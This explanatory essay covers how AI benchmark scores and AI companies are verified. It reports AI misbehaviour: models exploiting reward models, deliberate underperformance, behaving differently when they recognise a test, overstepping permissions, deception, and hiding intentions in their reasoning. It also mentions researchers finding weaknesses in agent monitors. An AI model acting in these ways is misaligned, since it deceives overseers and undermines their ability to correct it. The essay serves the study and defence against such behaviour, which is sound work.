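AI companies usually introduce a new model with its scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. They often run the tests themselves and choose which scores to advertise. A score matters to a buyer only as a prediction of how the model will behave in use. An outsider can try to confirm that the model got the reported score, that the test measures what it is supposed to, and, hardest of all, that a good result carries over to real work.

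### Two scores for one model

On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on puzzles, listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. But the model scored only 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

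The two setups differ in what information the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, uses memory features that the developer designed. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the setup discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Turning on the two memory features, which ChatGPT also uses, raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI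 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both sides have a point, because the scores support different claims. The 100% score is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as people do. It is more relevant to people who use the model through OpenAI's products. The 70.3% score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions and for predicting how well the model will work for a programmer who uses it without those features. The setup also affects which model ranks first.

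| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't show which setup produced each score. (The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from that page and must be an adapter score, because the standard one is so much lower.) The page lists OpenAI at 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score came from the standard setup and the September score from the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a standard score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so the like-for-like gain was 55 percentage points rather than 92. That is still enormous for two months. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

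### What ARC Prize's verification adds

ARC Prize runs the models itself on games that it keeps off the internet. Its testing policy requires developers to agree not to retain the games, although ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time because it has to send them to the developers' computers. It also compares scores on the hidden and public games to look for signs of leakage.

One unverified result shows why outside checks matter. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them as it plays. They reported 99% using two Claude models, when the best verified score was below 8%. However, they used the public games, which anyone can study while designing such software. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a second model and kept the higher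 score, which could raise the total but not lower it. The method may well be good, but the 99% doesn't show how it would do on one attempt at unseen games.

ARC Prize runs each setting once, but it tests several levels of reasoning effort and uses the best score as its headline result. This choice made little difference for GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, where all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

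The verifier, ARC Prize, also has ties to the companies it tests. Five AI labs sponsor ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize publishes its donors and its testing code, and promises that sponsors get no influence or special access. A panel of three academics reviews its general approach but not each result. ARC Prize doesn't always follow its own policy. It caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the reported costs for GPT-6 Astra were between $17,000 and $50,000. That is no reason to doubt the scores, but an outside panel that reviewed individual results would probably have asked about the extra cost.

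Verifying a score doesn't settle what it means. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than the human baseline, which is the median for only those people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so the model did much better than a typical person at these games. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that a perfect score proves general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the earlier model's result impressive but expected "loads of problems" on open-ended tasks.

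### A coding test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, once the most widely quoted test of AI programming, had worse flaws than an ambiguous setup. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before anyone fixed it, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see then determine whether the fix passes.

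OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as an improved version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to remove those whose tests would reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many such problems remained in the benchmark.

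OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

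OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 problems it didn't audit are perfect, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no one could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

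Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark. One problem required a setting that the description didn't spell out, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 rounds. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had seen part of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites research by Liang and colleagues in which models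 did worse on problems from outside the benchmark, which could be explained either by memorisation or by those problems being harder.

OpenAI's announcement came 18 months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders had found related faults much sooner. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 passing fixes for the older SWE-bench and found that the problem description gave away the solution in 33% of cases. Another 13% of the fixes passed despite being wrong. In March 2025, seven months after SWE-bench Verified was released, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) showed that wrong fixes could also pass its tests. On average, 7.8% of the passing fixes from three AI systems were incorrect. Companies kept reporting scores on the benchmark for almost another year.

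OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its advice. Models had already scored as high as 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones could account for only 70 points. Some broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

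OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because its audits cover models that compete with its own. But it was criticising a benchmark it had created, and anyone can check its examples because the problems are public. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

### Whether a passing fix is good enough to use

A project might still reject a correctly graded fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed fixes, for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, often because the fix didn't work properly rather than because of its style.

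At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the problems on its first attempt. This count is harsh because human programmers can usually revise a rejected fix, and maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable. The sample was also small, covering projects that account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

Larger jobs differ even more from the test. In METR's sample, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, describe it as mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects. A company with a large private program can't assume that a model will do as well there.

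### Looking for a planted objective

Coding tests measure what a model can do. It is harder to check whether a model has picked up an aim its developers didn't intend, because auditors don't know what to look for and, with an ordinary model, have no known answer to compare their findings with. Researchers can provide a known answer by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

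In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because it had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

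This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck. Three successes out of three also don't establish a high detection rate. If teams with full access found such objectives only 40% of the time, three independent teams would all succeed in about 6% of experiments. And because every team examined a faulty model, the experiment can't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

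In a later experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. They measured how often an AI investigator identified the behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for putting many varied questions to the model. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator. The value of deeper access therefore depends on the kind of fault and on whether the auditor can use what it reveals.

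In a test run by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. One of the more promising methods was to give a model extra training and see whether its performance jumped. This also raised suspicion about models that weren't deliberately underperforming, because they improved with training too.

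### When a model recognises a test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound, because a faulty model that recognises the test is more likely to pass it.

Suppose sound models pass a safety test 95% of the time and faulty ones 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 4.75. Now suppose that half of all faulty models recognise this kind of test and pass as often as a sound model would. The ratio becomes

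$$\frac{0.95}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 1.65$$

Repeating the test helps little when some models recognise it, just as ten reviewers who share an assumption are hardly better than two. If no model recognised the test, three passes in a row would multiply the odds that a model has no fault by more than 100, but when some do, no number of passes can multiply those odds by more than about 2. A failure is still informative, and multiplies the odds of a fault by 8.5, compared with 16 if no model recognised the test.

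Fewer models recognise a test as a test when it is more realistic. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described building tests from anonymised conversations with real users, partly for this reason. Outside auditors rarely have access to such conversations and usually have to invent their own.

### Comparing test results with behaviour after release

The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with what the model does after release. The Michigan researchers did this for Epic's sepsis model using their hospital's own records. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model, because most of the usage records belong to the developer and the model may do thousands of different jobs.

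Pre-release tests can also be too small to predict rare behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they have permission to do. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But if the test had 100 cases, a model that oversteps in 3% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing every case, and one that oversteps once in a thousand tasks would have about a 90% chance. At the lower rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would overstep about a thousand times a day.

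Reports from users can reveal problems that tests miss, but they are hard to compare with scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high scores. Users complained less about its intelligence than about its grasp of what they wanted, and Mowshowitz thought the model often went beyond the task. Yet it scored 37.6% for alignment on a professional work benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting.

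The benchmark result and the users' complaints may both be accurate, since a model can ask permission in an insurance task and overreach in a programming one. Dissatisfied users are also more likely to post comments, so the comments can't show how often the model goes wrong. An outsider could estimate the rate from a random sample of real tasks, but would need the developer's permission to see them.

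## Outside audits of AI companies

Outsiders have to examine an AI company itself to learn how well it guards a model against theft, what other models it runs internally, and who has the power to stop a release, because testing a released model doesn't show these things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Both tasks require access to information that the company doesn't publish. The audits would cover risks including misuse, unintended behaviour, stolen data or models, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

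The paper argues for auditing whole companies because a correct finding about one system can still mislead. A public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. A company may change a filter the week after the audit. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters the auditor tested.

Suppose a company runs ten systems and one has a serious fault. An auditor who picks two at random and examines them perfectly still has an 80% chance of missing it. If a company without such a fault always passes, a clean report multiplies the odds that there is none by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the company knows where the fault is and picks the two systems itself, a clean report may provide no evidence that its systems are free of serious faults.

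Several people who work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, co-wrote the paper. They know assessment work well but would also benefit from more demand for it.

### Four levels of assurance

According to the paper, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. They worked under confidential contracts, usually examined a system once, and depended on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Developers often published little about the evaluation methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators.

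The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The costs are the paper's own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
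| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings of important systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; any decision or process | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
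| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such testing could catch an obvious danger, but not an ability that takes skill to draw out or a second system that the company didn't mention.

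AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose results the company chose because they looked good. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could still miss a problem in a part of the company they didn't sample.

At AAL-3, auditors also account for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work and the declared projects used 70, the auditors would ask about the other 30. This could reveal a large secret training run. AAL-4 is for situations, such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which the audit must convince even a government that expects cheating.

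The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

### Cost, secrecy and false reassurance

Audit fees are small for the largest developers. California's main AI safety rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a million-dollar audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Senior engineers' time and any delay to a release could cost much more. A smaller company might struggle to pay, and the paper concedes that companies that skip audits could gain an advantage over those that don't.

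Secrecy is a more serious objection, because auditors' computers give thieves another way to reach a company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, its systems were probed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Financial auditors and companies considering a merger have long protected secrets by working on site, using monitored computers and limiting who sees what, and AI companies can do the same. Software that lets auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less advanced. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that no customers used. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

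Qualified auditors are also scarce. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a problem METR overlooks could be missed in reviews of all four. The paper suggests accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. That would increase the number of auditors, but most specialists would still come from the same small field as the companies' own safety teams.

Failures in other industries support the worry about false reassurance. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, and the Boeing 737 MAX, for which regulators relied too much on the manufacturer's own certification. It also describes an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

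The assurance levels should help close that gap for readers who look up what they mean. Other readers may see "AAL-1" as a seal of approval, although the paper acknowledges that some industries wouldn't call such a limited review an audit. A sentence that gives both the conclusion and what the auditor accepted without verifying would probably help more than a number.

The paper also recommends that a public body oversee the auditors, as one oversees American accountants, and that someone other than the company pay for AAL-3 audits. At the lower levels, it relies mainly on disclosure of financial ties and on limits to how much auditors depend on any one client.

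### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of a report on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The report argued that the models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR also received a critical review by another Anthropic team, sample test data and answers to its questions. The work took ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

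METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. A model penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Questions from Florida's reviewers had similarly led a hurricane modelling company to find its own copying error.

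METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't verify the company's estimates of the computing power behind the models.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in some of its evidence. For example, Anthropic cited experiments in which auditors found hidden objectives that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that auditors would find subtle ones. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

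METR was more critical of a later report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 2% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

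Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR was also concerned that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the results, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

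METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are a good reason to agree, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic could redact confidential material from this review or veto its publication, but did neither. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. That made the veto less harmful than New York employers' freedom to commission a bias audit and quietly discard it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. It published two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and one assuming Anthropic would correct its account of the survey,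 so readers can see what difference the correction made (METR 2026).

### Tests by METR and governments

Companies had varying control over the text of METR's other reviews. In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper, citing confidentiality. METR (2025) disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed.

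In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment covered one month, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could use in the public report. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

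Some narrower tests found more specific faults. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These tests resemble the penetration testing companies use to check their computer security. They probably helped Anthropic and OpenAI more than another opinion on overall risk would have, because the companies could fix each weakness and test it again.

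Government testers have also found faults that developers could fix. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had found that an attacker could combine the flaws to take over the computer, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some protections removed, and the institute sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. These details come from OpenAI, which had little reason to publicise tests that went badly and led to no fix.

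In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, CGTN (2026) reported.

### A release stopped by internal tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

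METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could not have stopped the release of the models, because Anthropic had already released them. OpenAI ran its internal tests before the planned release, when the company could still stop it. A developer's report that its own model failed is also more credible than a report that it passed, because a failure means the company has to give up a release.

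But outsiders can't tell from one shelved model how strict OpenAI's standards are. The company may have released other models with similar results, or relaxed the standards when a competitor was ahead. An auditor could check whether OpenAI set the pass mark beforehand and applied it to every model, including those it uses only internally.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The accord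 creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

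The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. One company could satisfy the accord with a year-long investigation and another with a week's review of its paperwork.

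Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that METR would publish its results. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has held early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. That rule doesn't cover ties such as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, which has existed since 2025, to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about this partnership.

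People other than Anthropic's managers may also be able to call for a review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint board members, was entitled to request an outside review of its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one when the company published its report. METR reviewed two sections of the company's report that autumn.

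### The dispute over access to OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo was to place six people at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

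*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because it lets OpenAI keep information secret while letting Apollo disclose that something was withheld.

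Goodfire is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that. Within weeks Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the auditors, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

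If Meinke is right, Apollo could do excellent work and still not know whether OpenAI's other training encourages models to deceive. Apollo's freedom to complain in public is valuable, since an auditor under a stricter contract might have had to accept the scope and stay silent. But while a public complaint can embarrass OpenAI, it can't force the company to share its files.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

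The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the American rules. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip the independent testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and find no qualified evaluator.

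California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, and to report how much outsiders were involved in evaluating each new model. A company that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports instead of mandatory audits.

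| | White House accord | EU code of practice | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Promised | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Not required |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The company | The company |
| Access | Not defined | Enough to test the model | Not defined |
| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, as described by the company |
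| Consequences | None in law | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules |

The rules also differ in what they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms. They judge that the two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms. But the EU's outside evaluators test models, so a company may follow the code without anyone ever examining how it makes decisions.

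Under all of these rules, the company still chooses its auditor, a choice the researchers in Gujarat took away. The accord's internal team, outside auditor and board committee resemble the layers of review inside a bank. But the accord doesn't provide for government examiners with legal powers, whose backing can help a bank's validators mount an effective challenge. As in Florida's reviews of hurricane models, outside specialists read confidential material, question the company's staff and, in METR's and Apollo's cases, publish an account of what they found. Florida also has detailed standards and a public vote, and insurers can't base their rates on a model the state hasn't accepted. Under the accord, an AI company can release a model whatever its auditor finds.
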